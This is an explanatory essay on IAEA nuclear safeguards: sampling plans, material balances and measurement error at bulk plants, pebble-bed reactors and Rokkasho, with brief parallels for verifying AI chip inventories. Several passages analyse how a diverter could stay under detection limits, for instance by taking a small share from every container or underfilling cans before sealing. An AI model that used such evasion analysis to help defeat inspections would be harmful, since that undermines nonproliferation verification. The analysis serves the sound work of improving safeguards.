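# Where sampling to a detection probability fails in large nuclear bulk-handling plants, and what follows for AI chip inventories

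## How a sampling plan reaches its detection probability, and what it assumes

Nuclear safeguards are the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, member states without nuclear weapons accept these checks on all their peaceful nuclear material. Plant operators keep accounts of their nuclear material, states report those accounts to the IAEA, and inspectors visit to check whether the material matches them.

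Inspectors can't measure everything, so they measure a sample large enough to detect a diversion (a removal for weapons or for unknown purposes) of a given size with a given probability. The method suits a store of sealed cans but works less well in plants that process tonnes of liquid, powder or gas. An inspector who had to account for a country's AI chips would start with the same calculation, and would face a long list of valuable objects, little time, and an owner who may have reasons to hide some of them.

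### The numbers that define the task

The aim of the standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, is "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". The agreement does not define "timely" or "significant". An advisory group of technical experts worked for several years on defining them, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. In a booklet on its methods, the IAEA (1985) conceded that physics alone could not determine the values, which rested on technical and political judgement.

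A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in high enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low enriched uranium. These amounts allow for losses in conversion and manufacture, so they are not critical masses.

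How soon inspectors must detect a diversion depends on how fast the diverter could use the material. The IAEA estimates a conversion time, which is how long a state with everything else ready would need to turn diverted material into metal weapon components. It is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for plutonium oxide, one to three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low enriched uranium. Timeliness goals adapt these times to what inspectors can manage at a real plant. In 1985 the goals ranged from at most four weeks for unirradiated plutonium and high enriched uranium to twelve months for low enriched and natural uranium. They are meant mainly for detecting abrupt diversion, the removal of a significant quantity within a short time. A diverter can also take small portions over many months until they add up to the same amount, which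 is called protracted diversion.

The detection probability is the chance that the inspection raises an alarm if a diversion of the stated size has taken place. The false-alarm rate is the chance of an alarm when nobody has diverted anything. In 1985 the IAEA planned its accountancy around a detection probability of 90 to 95% and a false-alarm rate below 5%. Its 2022 glossary lists standard sampling levels of 20, 50 and 90%, and gives 1% as a typical false-alarm rate. A detection probability of 95% with a false-alarm rate of 5% is a convenient standard case. Inspectors investigate each alarm rather than treating it as an accusation, and most turn out to have innocent causes, such as a recording mistake.

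### Items, bulk material and three sizes of defect

An item is a unit that inspectors can identify and count, such as a fuel assembly, a numbered drum or a sealed can. Bulk material is loose (liquid, gas or powder) or comes in many small units without individual identities. Somebody could in principle count uranium fuel pellets, but they are bulk material as long as nobody tracks them individually. A bulk-handling facility is a plant that holds or processes bulk material. Examples include enrichment plants, fuel factories and reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent fuel to recover its plutonium and uranium.

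When an item holds less than its label states, inspectors call the shortfall a defect. In a gross defect, all or most of the declared material is missing. In a partial defect, a noticeable part is missing but some remains. In a bias defect, so little is missing that any instrument would give a reading close to the declared amount. The distinction matters because the diverter chooses the size of the defects, which determines how many items he has to tamper with.

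### The sample size

Suppose a store lists N cans and somebody has tampered with r of them. An inspector draws n cans at random. Any one tampered can escapes the draw with probability 1 − n/N, and all r of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^r. Setting this equal to β, the miss probability the inspector will tolerate, and solving for n gives the formula in the IAEA glossary:

n = N(1 − β^(1/r)), rounded up to a whole number.

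The value of r is the amount the inspector wants to be able to detect divided by the quantity missing from each tampered can, again rounded up. The formula is an approximation. An exact calculation for drawing without replacement (the hypergeometric distribution) gives a slightly smaller chance of a miss, so the formula tends to give a sample a can or so larger than needed.

In a store of 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, a diverter who empties cans completely needs four of them to take 8 kg. If the goal is to detect that loss with 95% probability, β is 0.05. The fourth root of 0.05 is about 0.473, and 200 × (1 − 0.473) rounds up to 106, so inspectors need to sample 106 cans, more than half the store. The last few percentage points of detection probability add the most cans per point: 90% would need 88 cans, 50% would need 32, and 20% only 11.

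The diverter may prefer to take less from more cans:

| Plutonium taken from each can | Cans needed for 8 kg | Cans to measure for 95% detection | Shortfall the instrument must notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 kg (all of it) | 4 | 106 | 100% |
| 1 kg | 8 | 63 | 50% |
| 0.2 kg | 40 | 15 | 10% |

Spreading the theft over more cans reduces the sample needed, because a random sample is more likely to include a tampered can. When r is large, the sample is close to 3N/r, which gives the 15 cans in the bottom row. But each tampered can is then missing less material, so the instrument must be more precise. Inspectors therefore split the sample among methods of different precision. Here they might check 106 cans with a quick radiation detector, measure 63 of those well enough to notice a half-empty can, and send material from 15 of the 63 for careful analysis. The diverter gains nothing by mixing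 his methods. If he empties two cans and takes half the material from four more, the chance that inspectors miss the theft is β^(2/4) × β^(4/8), which is still β.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

Four assumptions stand behind these figures, and each of the difficult plants and stores breaks at least one of them.

The list of items has to be complete, because inspectors can only sample items that are on it. This assumption fails whenever material sits outside a labelled container. Hold-up, for example, is the material left in equipment, pipes and filters after a plant has shut down for inventory. Operators mostly estimate it from models of the equipment, with larger errors than in their ordinary measurements. Hold-up was the difficulty at Tokai in Japan. At THORP, a British reprocessing plant, material leaked out of the vessels where it was recorded in the accounts. For AI chips,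 completeness may be the weakest assumption, because a chip that its owner never declares cannot appear in any sample.

Items must also stay in place during the inspection. The IAEA lists borrowing as a known method of concealment, in which a state replaces missing material with material from another site until the inspectors have left. Inspectors use seals and cameras partly to ensure that they count each item exactly once. An enrichment plant that runs continuously cannot keep its material in place, because the uranium is always moving through the machines as a gas. The condition is also hard to meet for chips, because an owner can move them from one data centre to another between visits.

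The sample also has to be random, with every item equally likely to be chosen. If an operator can predict which items will be chosen, or keep some out of reach, the calculated detection probability no longer holds, whatever the sample size. Access can also be limited without any intent to deceive. At reprocessing plants such as THORP and Japan's Rokkasho, radiation keeps people away from much of the equipment, so inspectors can measure only where the designers left access.

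Finally, the inspector must recognise a defective item when measuring it. The true detection probability depends on both the chance of selecting a defective item and the chance of identifying it, so it can fall below the planned level. In the store above, suppose the instrument flags a half-empty can only 50% of the time. Measuring 63 cans then detects the diversion with a probability of about 75%, instead of the planned 95%. The inspector could restore the 95% by measuring 125 cans, provided that the instrument's errors are independent from can to can.

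That proviso does not hold when somebody takes a little from each of thousands of containers. The missing amount may then be smaller than an error that all the readings share, and taking more measurements does not reduce that error. The same problem affects the whole plant at Rokkasho, where the error in a year's accounts can exceed a significant quantity. Chips are easier to account for, because an inspector only needs to count them to establish that one is missing.

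### The material balance

Sampling a store of cans tests a list. In a plant that dissolves, mixes and presses its material, no list of items survives from one month to the next, and inspectors need a second tool. It rests on the conservation of matter. The operator draws a boundary around part of the plant, measures everything that crosses it, and at intervals (usually once a year) measures everything inside. The result is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

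MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory.

A fuel plant might begin the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receive 900 kg, ship 880 kg and find 315 kg at the closing inventory. Its MUF is 5 kg.

For items, MUF should be zero. If 500 sealed assemblies went in and none came out, 500 should be there, and a count of 499 means either an error in the books or a missing assembly. For bulk material, each of the four terms is the sum of many measurements. *MAPIT User's Guide* (Shoman, 2024), a manual for accountancy software from Sandia National Laboratories, notes that no measurement except counting is completely accurate. A bulk plant where nobody has diverted material will therefore rarely report a MUF of zero, and will sometimes report a negative one, which means that more plutonium was measured than the records account for. Hold-up, unmeasured losses and diversion can all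 add to the figure.

The same problem arises between plants. The shipper/receiver difference is the amount a shipper declares for a batch minus the amount the receiver measures. If the shipper declares 100 kg and the receiver measures 95 kg, the 5 kg difference may be due to an error by either party or theft in transit.

Inspectors need to know how large MUF would be from measurement error alone. They gauge this with sigma-MUF, the standard deviation MUF would have if nothing were missing. In the simplest case, the errors in the four terms are independent, and sigma-MUF is the square root of the sum of their variances.

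Measurement errors are either random or systematic. In the usual safeguards model, as Shoman sets it out, a measured value is the true value times (1 + random error + systematic error). Averaging reduces random error, which varies independently between measurements, but not systematic error, which is common to many measurements, for instance when a scale is badly calibrated.

### How large a loss must be

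A MUF adds up many small errors, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution (the bell curve). Inspectors therefore treat MUF as normal, with a standard deviation of sigma-MUF and a mean of zero if nothing is missing. They raise an alarm when the observed MUF exceeds a set threshold. For a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is 1.645 sigma-MUF, because a normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time.

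Now let an amount M go missing. The errors are as large as before, but the distribution of MUF moves up and centres on M. The alarm sounds if MUF exceeds 1.645 sigma-MUF, and the probability of that is

detection probability = Φ(M/sigma-MUF − 1.645),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With M at zero the formula returns the 5% false-alarm rate, as it should. A loss equal to one sigma-MUF sounds the alarm about 26% of the time, and a loss of two sigma-MUF about 64%.

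For the test to detect a loss M with 95% probability at a 5% false-alarm rate, the bracket must equal 1.645, so M must be 1.645 + 1.645 = 3.29 times sigma-MUF. To detect the loss of one significant quantity of plutonium (8 kg) with that probability, a plant needs a sigma-MUF of no more than 2.4 kg.

The factor depends on the tolerated false-alarm rate, and rises to about 3.97 when that rate is 1%. *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, by Burr, Bonner and colleagues, describes alarm thresholds between two and three sigma. With a three-sigma threshold, a loss must reach about 4.6 sigma-MUF to be detected with the same 95% probability. All these figures assume that sigma-MUF is known, but in practice it is estimated from past measurements. Poor instruments increase sigma-MUF, so larger losses can go undetected.

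A diverter can exploit that band by removing material, keeping the books accurate about what remains, and trusting that the resulting MUF will pass for measurement error. The IAEA calls this diversion into MUF. He can also overstate poorly verified entries, such as waste and discards, until MUF is small enough not to raise suspicion. Or he can declare half-empty cans as full. The missing material then doesn't show up in MUF, and only an inspector who measures the cans will find the gap. Inspectors at a bulk plant therefore need the material balance to detect removals when the books are accurate, and sampling to detect false entries.

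### The expected errors, and the plant size they allow

The smallest achievable sigma-MUF depends on the type of plant. The IAEA publishes the relative uncertainty it expects when an operator closes a balance under normal conditions, and compares each plant's sigma-MUF with it. If that relative uncertainty applies to the amount of material passing through the balance, the factor 3.29 gives a ceiling on that amount. Above the ceiling, the test has less than a 95% probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity.

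| Type of plant or store | Expected uncertainty (one standard deviation) | Ceiling for one balance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% | 11,400 kg uranium-235 |
| Uranium fabrication | 0.3% | 7,600 kg uranium-235 |
| Plutonium fabrication | 0.5% | 490 kg plutonium |
| Uranium reprocessing | 0.8% | 2,850 kg uranium-235 |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% | 240 kg plutonium |
| Separate scrap storage | 4% | 61 kg plutonium |
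| Separate waste storage | 25% | 10 kg plutonium |

The ceilings come from simple arithmetic, assuming low enriched material in the uranium rows and plutonium in the scrap and waste rows. Scrap and waste do badly because their composition varies from drum to drum.

In the 1970s, the IAEA drew these percentages from operating experience, and they remain in its 2022 glossary. The agency does revise its figures for single measurements, such as one weighing or one laboratory analysis, most recently in *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022). For whole balances, the old values are still the standard. A modern plant may do better than these values, so the ceilings are a guide to where problems begin and can't show whether a particular site has them.

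In 1985 the IAEA judged that at most bulk plants then operating it could still set the amount to be detected at one significant quantity or less. At the others, it argued, inspectors aiming to detect a larger amount would still have some chance of detecting a smaller one. The formula supports this, but the chance falls quickly. With a sigma-MUF of 8 kg, a loss of 8 kg of plutonium triggers the alarm about one time in four. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* recounts that in 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded that the IAEA could not meet its detection goals at large plutonium plants. The table makes his conclusion plausible for a plant that closes its books once a year, because its ceiling for plutonium reprocessing is 240 kg and the designers of Rokkasho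 planned for several tonnes.

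## A little taken from each of thousands of containers

A hypothetical store holds 4,000 sealed cans, each containing 2 kg of plutonium as oxide powder. The total is 8 tonnes, so one significant quantity, 8 kg, is a thousandth of the stock. A diverter could get 8 kg by emptying four cans or by taking smaller portions from more of them. The table gives the sample size needed for a 95% chance of drawing at least one can with plutonium missing, and the largest measurement error at which the inspector would still notice the shortfall in that can.

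| Taken from each can | Cans short | Cans in the sample | Largest tolerable error in measuring one can |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 kg (all of it) | 4 | 2,109 | 30% |
| 200 g (10%) | 40 | 289 | 3% |
| 20 g (1%) | 400 | 30 | 0.3% |
| 2 g (0.1%) | 4,000 | 1 | 0.03% |

The last column is the shortfall divided by 3.29, the factor for 95% detection at a 5% false-alarm rate. In the bottom row every can is short, so sampling one is enough. The usual sample-size formula gives three because it is an approximation.

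The last column also overstates the tolerable error a little, because it treats each can as the only one tested. An inspector who tests 289 cans at a 5% false-alarm rate each should expect about 14 false alarms even if nothing has been taken. To keep the false-alarm rate for the whole inspection at 5%, he has to set the threshold for each can at about 3.6 standard deviations, which lowers the tolerable error from 3% to about 1.9%. For the sample of 30, the same correction lowers it from 0.3% to about 0.22%.

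Real cans don't all hold the same amount, and *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when a diverter empties as few cans as possible. If three of the 4,000 cans held 2.7 kg each, he would need to empty only those three, and inspectors would have to sample 2,527 cans instead of 2,109 to keep the same chance of detection.

### What the instruments can do

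The IAEA's International Target Values give the random and systematic errors that a typical laboratory or inspection team should achieve with each measurement method under normal conditions. They are neither legal requirements nor the best results possible. The IAEA bases its estimates on more than 30 years of paired data, which match an operator's declared value for an item with an inspector's measurement of it. Outside experts then review the estimates. The first set appeared in 1993, and contributors to the 2022 edition proposed replacing the ten-year cycle with continuous review.

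These are the values that matter for plutonium oxide, each as one standard deviation:

| Measurement | Random error | Systematic error | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighing on an electronic balance (up to 20 kg) | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Gravimetry | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.07% |
| Titration | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.21% |
| K-edge densitometry, on dissolved powder | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.42% |
| Neutron counting of a closed can | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

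Neutron counting is a form of non-destructive assay. The can stays shut while a detector around it counts the neutrons that the plutonium emits. The three methods above it in the table are forms of destructive analysis, which requires opening the can and removing a gram or two of powder. In gravimetry, a chemist converts the powder to a pure compound and weighs it. In titration, the chemist dissolves the powder and measures how much of a reagent it consumes. K-edge densitometry measures how strongly the dissolved plutonium absorbs X-rays. Because the sample may differ slightly from the rest of the can, sampling adds a random error of 0.1%. The IAEA has not yet set a value for the systematic part of the sampling error.

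A neutron counter can easily detect that 10% of a can's contents is missing, but not 1%. Detecting a 1% shortfall requires an error of no more than 0.22%. Weighing the can and analysing a sample by gravimetry gives a combined error of about 0.13%, which is within that limit. Titration, at about 0.24%, is slightly above it.

Detecting a 0.1% shortfall in a can requires a measurement precise to 0.03%, which only weighing achieves. A diverter can defeat weighing by replacing the plutonium oxide he takes with the same weight of uranium oxide, so the can's weight still matches its label. Finding the substitution requires chemical analysis, whose errors are too large to reveal it in a single can.

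Published counting times give a rough idea of how long each sample would take to measure. The Target Values for the isotopic make-up of plutonium assume a 600-second gamma-ray spectrum in most cases. At that rate, one detector would need about 352 hours, or 44 eight-hour shifts, to measure 2,109 cans, excluding the time to move them. Checking only that plutonium is present would be quicker. The 289 cans would need about 48 hours of gamma-ray counting as well as the neutron counts, because an inspector needs the isotopic make-up to convert a neutron count into a mass.

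K-edge densitometry can stand in for chemical analysis, at three runs of 1,000 to 3,000 seconds per sample. One sample then takes 50 minutes to two and a half hours to measure, and thirty take 25 to 75 hours. Dissolving the powder and shipping it to a laboratory take additional time. On these figures, the crudest theft takes the most measurement time to guard against. The theft of 2 g from every can appears to take the least, but only if the instrument can detect a 2 g loss.

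### Where averaging stops

If the inspector's method has a random error of 0.5% and no systematic error, a shortfall of 0.1% in a single can is a fifth of a standard deviation. The detection probability is then Φ(0.2 − 1.645), or about 7%, barely above the 5% chance of an alarm when nothing is missing.

He can do much better by averaging. With n cans, the random error of the average is 0.5%/√n, and every can in the sample is short by the same 0.1%. For 95% detection, the shortfall has to equal 3.29 times the error of the average:

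0.1% = 3.29 × 0.5%/√n

This gives √n = 16.45, so n = 271. Measuring 271 cans would reveal the theft, although no single reading would look suspicious. At K-edge speeds, the measurements would take 226 to 678 hours. This theft is therefore among the slowest to detect, even though it seemed to need a sample of only one can.

Detection also depends on how the inspector tests those 271 readings. If he compares each can with its own threshold, set so that the whole inspection has a 5% false-alarm rate, he detects the theft only about 10% of the time. He can instead average the differences between declared and measured values and scale the result up to the whole store, which gives what the IAEA calls the D statistic. According to *The effectiveness of sampling plans*, the agency's plans assume tests of one item at a time, and adding a test on the summed difference for a group of similar items makes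 bias defects easier to detect.

All this changes once the readings share an error. Suppose the method has a systematic error of 0.1% as well, perhaps because the reference material used for calibration was slightly off. The error of the average is then

√((0.5%)²/n + (0.1%)²).

The first term shrinks as the sample grows, but the second stays where it is. With 271 cans the total is 0.105%, and the detection probability is about 25% instead of 95%. With all 4,000 cans it is 0.1003%. However often the inspector measures them, the error cannot fall below 0.1%, which equals the shortfall he is looking for, and the detection probability cannot rise above

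Φ(0.1/0.1 − 1.645) = Φ(−0.645) ≈ 26%.

If someone steals 0.1% of the material from every container, the readings are the same as if nothing were missing and the instrument read 0.1% low. Taking more readings measures the discrepancy more precisely, but it doesn't show whether theft or the instrument caused it.

Both errors in this example are plausible. A random error of 0.5% lies between the Target Values for K-edge densitometry and neutron counting, and a systematic error of 0.1% lies between those for titration and gravimetry. If every can in the store were measured with errors equal to the Target Values, neutron counting would detect the theft about 7% of the time, titration about 16%, and gravimetry combined with weighing about 58%. Even the 58% is optimistic, because the operator's declared values also contain measurement errors. If those include an independent systematic error of the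 same size, the figure drops to about 37%.

A shared error matters more in a larger store. In the model store, 0.1% of the stock is a significant quantity, 8 kg. To take 8 kg from a store of 400 cans, a diverter would have to remove 1% from every can, ten times the shared error, and inspectors would detect the loss in the average. Above about 1,200 cans, or 2.4 tonnes of plutonium, the average no longer reliably reveals the theft. Dividing a larger store into several rooms doesn't help if inspectors measure every room with the same instrument and the same calibration.

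Recalibrating helps, up to a point. The IAEA separates short-term systematic errors, which change from one period to the next, from long-term ones, which persist for as long as the analysis runs. If each calibration introduced an independent error of 0.1%, inspectors could average over calibrations as well as cans. They would need at least 12 calibrations to reach a 95% chance of detection; with 15, about 970 cans would be enough. Recalibrating doesn't remove long-term bias. Inspectors can estimate that bias by measuring reference standards and correct for it, but the correction is also uncertain, so some bias remains.

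Inspectors don't know the exact size of their measurement errors either. Burr (2016) simulated tests on single items and on the D statistic while varying the number of items verified and the number of earlier measurements from which inspectors had estimated their errors. If the true systematic error is 0.1%, inspectors who assume 0.05% will get too many false alarms, and those who assume 0.2% will miss thefts they could have caught.

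Opening 4,000 sealed cans under cameras, removing 2 g from each and closing them again would be extremely laborious. An operator who fills the cans can more easily put 2 g too little into each one before it is sealed and declare the full amount. The seals would not reveal the shortfall, because they only show whether a can has been opened since it was sealed. This method requires material that can be divided into any amount, so it would not work with chips, which stop working if a thousandth of them is removed.

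### Plans that combine methods, and the diverter who knows them

As in the store of 200 cans, inspectors split the sample among methods of different precision. The IAEA calls this a nested plan, and it is meant to minimise the number of the most precise measurements. *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, by Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, sets out the calculation level by level. If there is a limit on how many measurements of each kind fit into one visit, inspectors can use an optimised plan that takes it into account. If they find a defect, they draw up a follow-up plan with further samples.

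An obvious nested plan for the model store would take its sample sizes from the first table: a quick radiation check on 2,109 cans, neutron counts on 289 of those, and chemical analysis of 30 of the 289. This plan catches the thefts it was designed for, but it can miss others. Suppose the quick check flags a can only if at least half the plutonium is gone. A diverter who knows this takes just under half from each of nine cans. The quick check flags none of them, and the chance that none is among the 289 cans selected for neutron counting is (1 − 289/4,000)⁹, or about 51%.

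The remedy is to size each sample for the largest theft per can that the cruder method might miss. For the neutron counter, this means eight cans that are each half empty, which requires a sample of 1,250. With its threshold set high enough to avoid false alarms across that many cans, the counter reliably flags shortfalls of about 6% or more. The chemical sample must therefore be large enough to detect a theft of 6% from each of 67 cans, which takes 175 cans instead of 30. This raises the K-edge time from 25–75 hours to 146–438 hours.

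These figures are conservative, because the neutron counter would still flag some of the cans that are only 4 or 5% short. Franklin (1988), in *A Comparison of Some Algorithms for Sample Size Determination in Inventory Verification*, described a method that takes into account such partial detection by the cruder measurements when it sets the size of the more precise sample. The method can also handle errors shared between measurements, and he compared its cost with that of other algorithms.

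The aim is to keep the diverter from lowering the chance of detection by choosing how to spread the falsification across containers. Sanborn (1981), in *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification*, derived smaller sample sizes for which the detection probability still depends only on the total amount falsified, a property he considered valuable.

The property holds only down to the smallest shortfall the best method can detect. A well-informed diverter would stay below that limit, most naturally by taking 2 g from every can. Adding another layer to the sampling plan won't stop him. Inspectors would need to reduce the error their measurements share, or find a way to watch the cans being filled.

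Combined plans are also used or being studied for objects much larger than cans. *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) covers three instruments for checking used reactor fuel under water. Two of them image Cherenkov light, a glow that irradiated fuel produces in water, and the IAEA has approved them for finding gross defects. The third is a tomograph, which builds a cross-section of a fuel assembly from its gamma radiation and can show a single missing fuel pin.

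### Pebble-bed reactors

Power reactors normally count as item facilities because their fuel assemblies are large and individually identifiable. Pebble-bed reactors differ because their fuel consists of pebbles, graphite spheres 4 to 6 cm across that each contain thousands of tiny coated fuel particles. A core can hold hundreds of thousands of pebbles. Fresh ones enter at the top while the reactor runs, move down through the core and come out at the bottom. Most pass through several times before going to a storage bin. China has started up two pebble-bed reactors, and companies in the United States are developing others.

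A machine can count fuel pebbles like items, but nobody tracks them individually. Méndez Torres, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *A Safeguards Perspective on Pebble Bed Modular Reactors (PBMR)*, therefore compare the reactor to a bulk-handling facility, and call keeping track of thousands of constantly moving pebbles "a daunting task". A preliminary study of a South African design, the Pebble Bed Modular Reactor, by several US laboratories and published by Idaho National Laboratory, concluded that the IAEA's existing inspection criteria did not fit, whether the plant was classed with ordinary light-water reactors or with those that refuel while running.

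In the South African design, a spent pebble would contain about 0.12 g of plutonium, so a significant quantity would take about 66,700 pebbles. The plans called for ten storage tanks of roughly 620,000 pebbles each. A full tank would therefore hold about 74 kg of plutonium, more than nine significant quantities. Pebbles build up plutonium as they burn, so the number a diverter needs depends on how often they have passed through the core. Oak Ridge National Laboratory calculated the mass and volume a diverter would have to remove for each pass.

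Even with perfect measurements, sampling is of limited use here because it can detect dummy pebbles but not missing ones. An inspector may draw a numbered can that has been emptied, because the can is still on the list, but a pebble removed from a bin leaves nothing to draw. If a diverter replaced 66,700 pebbles in one well-mixed tank with plain graphite dummies, a random sample of 28 pebbles would have a 95% chance of including at least one dummy. If he removed the pebbles without replacing them, inspectors would have to rely on the count.

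*Safeguards-system for pebble bed reactors* describes a scheme based on counting for the THTR, a 300-megawatt German pebble-bed reactor. Automatic counters register every pebble that enters or leaves the core, and the building's layout forces all pebbles past them. Seals, cameras and physical barriers cover the rest, partly to reduce inspectors' work.

Counts also have errors, and at this scale they start to matter. To detect the loss of 66,700 pebbles with 95% probability, the standard deviation of the count can be at most about 20,300. That is 3.3% of the pebbles in one tank, which is easy to achieve, but only 0.33% of the pebbles in all ten. A counter with a systematic error of 0.5% would give an uncertainty of 31,000 pebbles across the ten tanks, and would detect the loss only about 69% of the time.

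The stolen pebbles would, however, be hard to hide. They are 6 cm across and intensely radioactive, and 66,700 of them fill about 12 cubic metres. Even spread over a year, the theft would mean moving about 180 pebbles a day, in shielded containers, past the cameras and radiation detectors. Containment and surveillance therefore contribute more to detection here than in a store of plutonium cans, where the amount taken each day might fit in a pocket.

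Counting pebbles also does not show how much plutonium they contain. Operators can measure each pebble's burnup as it leaves the core to decide whether to send it through again. They can also compare these measurements with a reactor model's predictions to estimate the plutonium in the whole population of pebbles. An error in the model, like a badly calibrated scale, would affect the estimate for every pebble.

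## The yearly balance at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant

Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited has spent decades building a plant at Rokkasho, a village in northern Japan, to recover plutonium and uranium from spent reactor fuel. The plant is designed to process 800 tonnes of fuel a year. The fuel is about 1% plutonium, so the plant would handle roughly 8,000 kg of it a year, or 1,000 significant quantities. When the IAEA started planning for the plant in 1987, its inspectors' main experience of reprocessing came from two much smaller plants, one at Karlsruhe in Germany (about 30 tonnes of fuel a year) and one at Tokai in Japan (about 100 tonnes).

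The plant is still unfinished, so any figure for a full year's balance is a calculation from the design. The operator has repeatedly postponed its completion, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026), which reprints a Japan Times article from September. AP's *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (2026) reported in June that Japan's fuel recycling plan had stalled. Even the planned test runs with real spent fuel were to separate about 3.5 tonnes of plutonium, compared with 259 kg at Tokai in 2004, according to *Data*, a page on Japan's plutonium stocks by CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power.

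### The route of the plutonium

Spent fuel assemblies wait in storage ponds, where inspectors can count them. Machines then chop them up and drop the pieces into hot nitric acid, which dissolves the fuel and leaves short lengths of metal cladding, called hulls. From this point on, the plutonium is bulk material. The solution collects in the input accountability tank, where the operator makes the first precise measurement of the plutonium entering the process. Chemical extraction separates the plutonium from the uranium and the intensely radioactive fission products, and evaporators concentrate it. The plutonium nitrate then flows through a pipe to a conversion plant, which turns it into a mixed powder of plutonium and uranium oxides and fills canisters with it. Some plutonium leaves with the waste, on the hulls, in the liquid that the plant turns into glass, and in crates of lightly contaminated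 rubbish.

In the yearly balance, the plutonium measured in the input tank counts as receipts, and the plutonium in canisters and waste counts as shipments. There is no equally good measurement upstream to check the input tank measurement against. Reactor operators calculate the plutonium in their spent fuel rather than measuring it, and the calculations are inaccurate, particularly for boiling water reactors, according to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995).

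### A year's uncertainty

At Rokkasho, the 1% uncertainty that the IAEA expects of a plutonium reprocessing plant comes to 80 kg a year, or ten significant quantities. If 8 kg went missing over the year, the probability of an alarm would be

Φ(8/80 − 1.645) = Φ(−1.545) ≈ 6%.

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the yearly balance hardly distinguishes between a plant that has lost a bomb's worth of plutonium and one that has lost none. Better measurements would help, but they would have to be very much better:

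| Uncertainty of the yearly balance | Sigma-MUF | Chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg | Smallest loss detectable with 95% probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 80 kg | 6% | 263 kg |
| 0.2% | 16 kg | 13% | 53 kg |
| 0.1% | 8 kg | 26% | 26 kg |
| 0.03% | 2.4 kg | 95% | 8 kg |

Adding up several years' balances does little to improve detection. Suppose a diverter takes 8 kg every year for ten years, 80 kg in all. If the errors in different years were independent, sigma-MUF for the decade would be the yearly 80 kg times √10, or about 253 kg, and the chance of detection would rise only to about 9%. If the same bias ran through all ten years, the chance would stay at 6%.

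### Where the error comes from

The operator calculates the amount of plutonium in the input tank by multiplying the volume of solution by its plutonium concentration. To measure the volume, the operator bubbles air through tubes that dip into the liquid. The pressure needed to push the air out gives the liquid's depth and density, and a calibration curve drawn up before the plant starts converts depth into volume. A laboratory measures the concentration from a sample.

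A rough error budget shows which of these steps contributes the most error. It assumes that the year's 8,000 kg of plutonium passes through the input tank in 400 batches of 20 kg and leaves in product batches of the same size. The table takes its target errors for the concentration in the input tank, the analysis of the product and the waste tanks from the Office of Technology Assessment. The errors for volume and sampling, and the 40 kg of plutonium in the waste, are illustrative assumptions.

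| Source of error | Size | Contribution to sigma-MUF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input concentration, systematic | 0.3% | 24 kg |
| Input volume, systematic | 0.2% | 16 kg |
| Product analysis, systematic | 0.15% | 12 kg |
| Waste, systematic | 25% of 40 kg | 10 kg |
| Input concentration, random | 0.6% per batch | 2.4 kg |
| Input sampling, random | 0.3% per batch | 1.2 kg |
| Product analysis, random | 0.15% per batch | 0.6 kg |
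| All sources (root of the summed squares) | | 33 kg |

The random errors largely cancel across batches. A random error of 0.6% is 0.12 kg in one batch and grows to only 2.4 kg over 400 batches. The systematic error of 0.3% is half as large in each batch but adds up to 24 kg. If the operator measured every batch twice, sigma-MUF would fall by less than 0.1 kg.

The waste holds only 0.5% of the plutonium in this example but contributes almost as much error as the analysis of the entire product.

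Even if every measurement met its accuracy target, the yearly balance would detect a loss of 8 kg only about 8% of the time, and the error budget leaves out errors in measuring the material still inside the plant. Real measurements may be less accurate. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that in 1993 specialists from the IAEA and elsewhere reported biases of more than 1% in solution measurements, ten times the expected values. A 1% bias in measuring the input tank would by itself account for the full 80 kg.

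Engineers working on THORP, the British plant of similar capacity, expected a lower sigma-MUF, about 6.7 kg, for a yearly balance taken after washing out the equipment. This was a design target, and they cautioned that the plant might not achieve it. If it did, the balance would detect an 8 kg loss about a third of the time and a 22 kg loss 95% of the time.

Systematic errors often have mundane causes. Before installing the input tank at Rokkasho, Japanese engineers built an exact copy at a demonstration facility to study how well they could measure its contents. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) reports that the real tank still had a serious flaw. Protective sheaths surrounded the dip tubes, and during trials without spent fuel, air collected under the sheaths and distorted the pressure readings. The operator cut the sheaths away at the IAEA's request,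 which was very expensive and time-consuming. If the sheaths had stayed, the readings for batch after batch would have been wrong for the same reason.

Recalibrating the tanks later is awkward too. For the original calibrations, staff set up equipment inside shielded cells and added measured amounts of liquid directly to the tanks. Those cells are closed during operation, so staff have to add the liquid from outside, through pipes they may not have used the first time.

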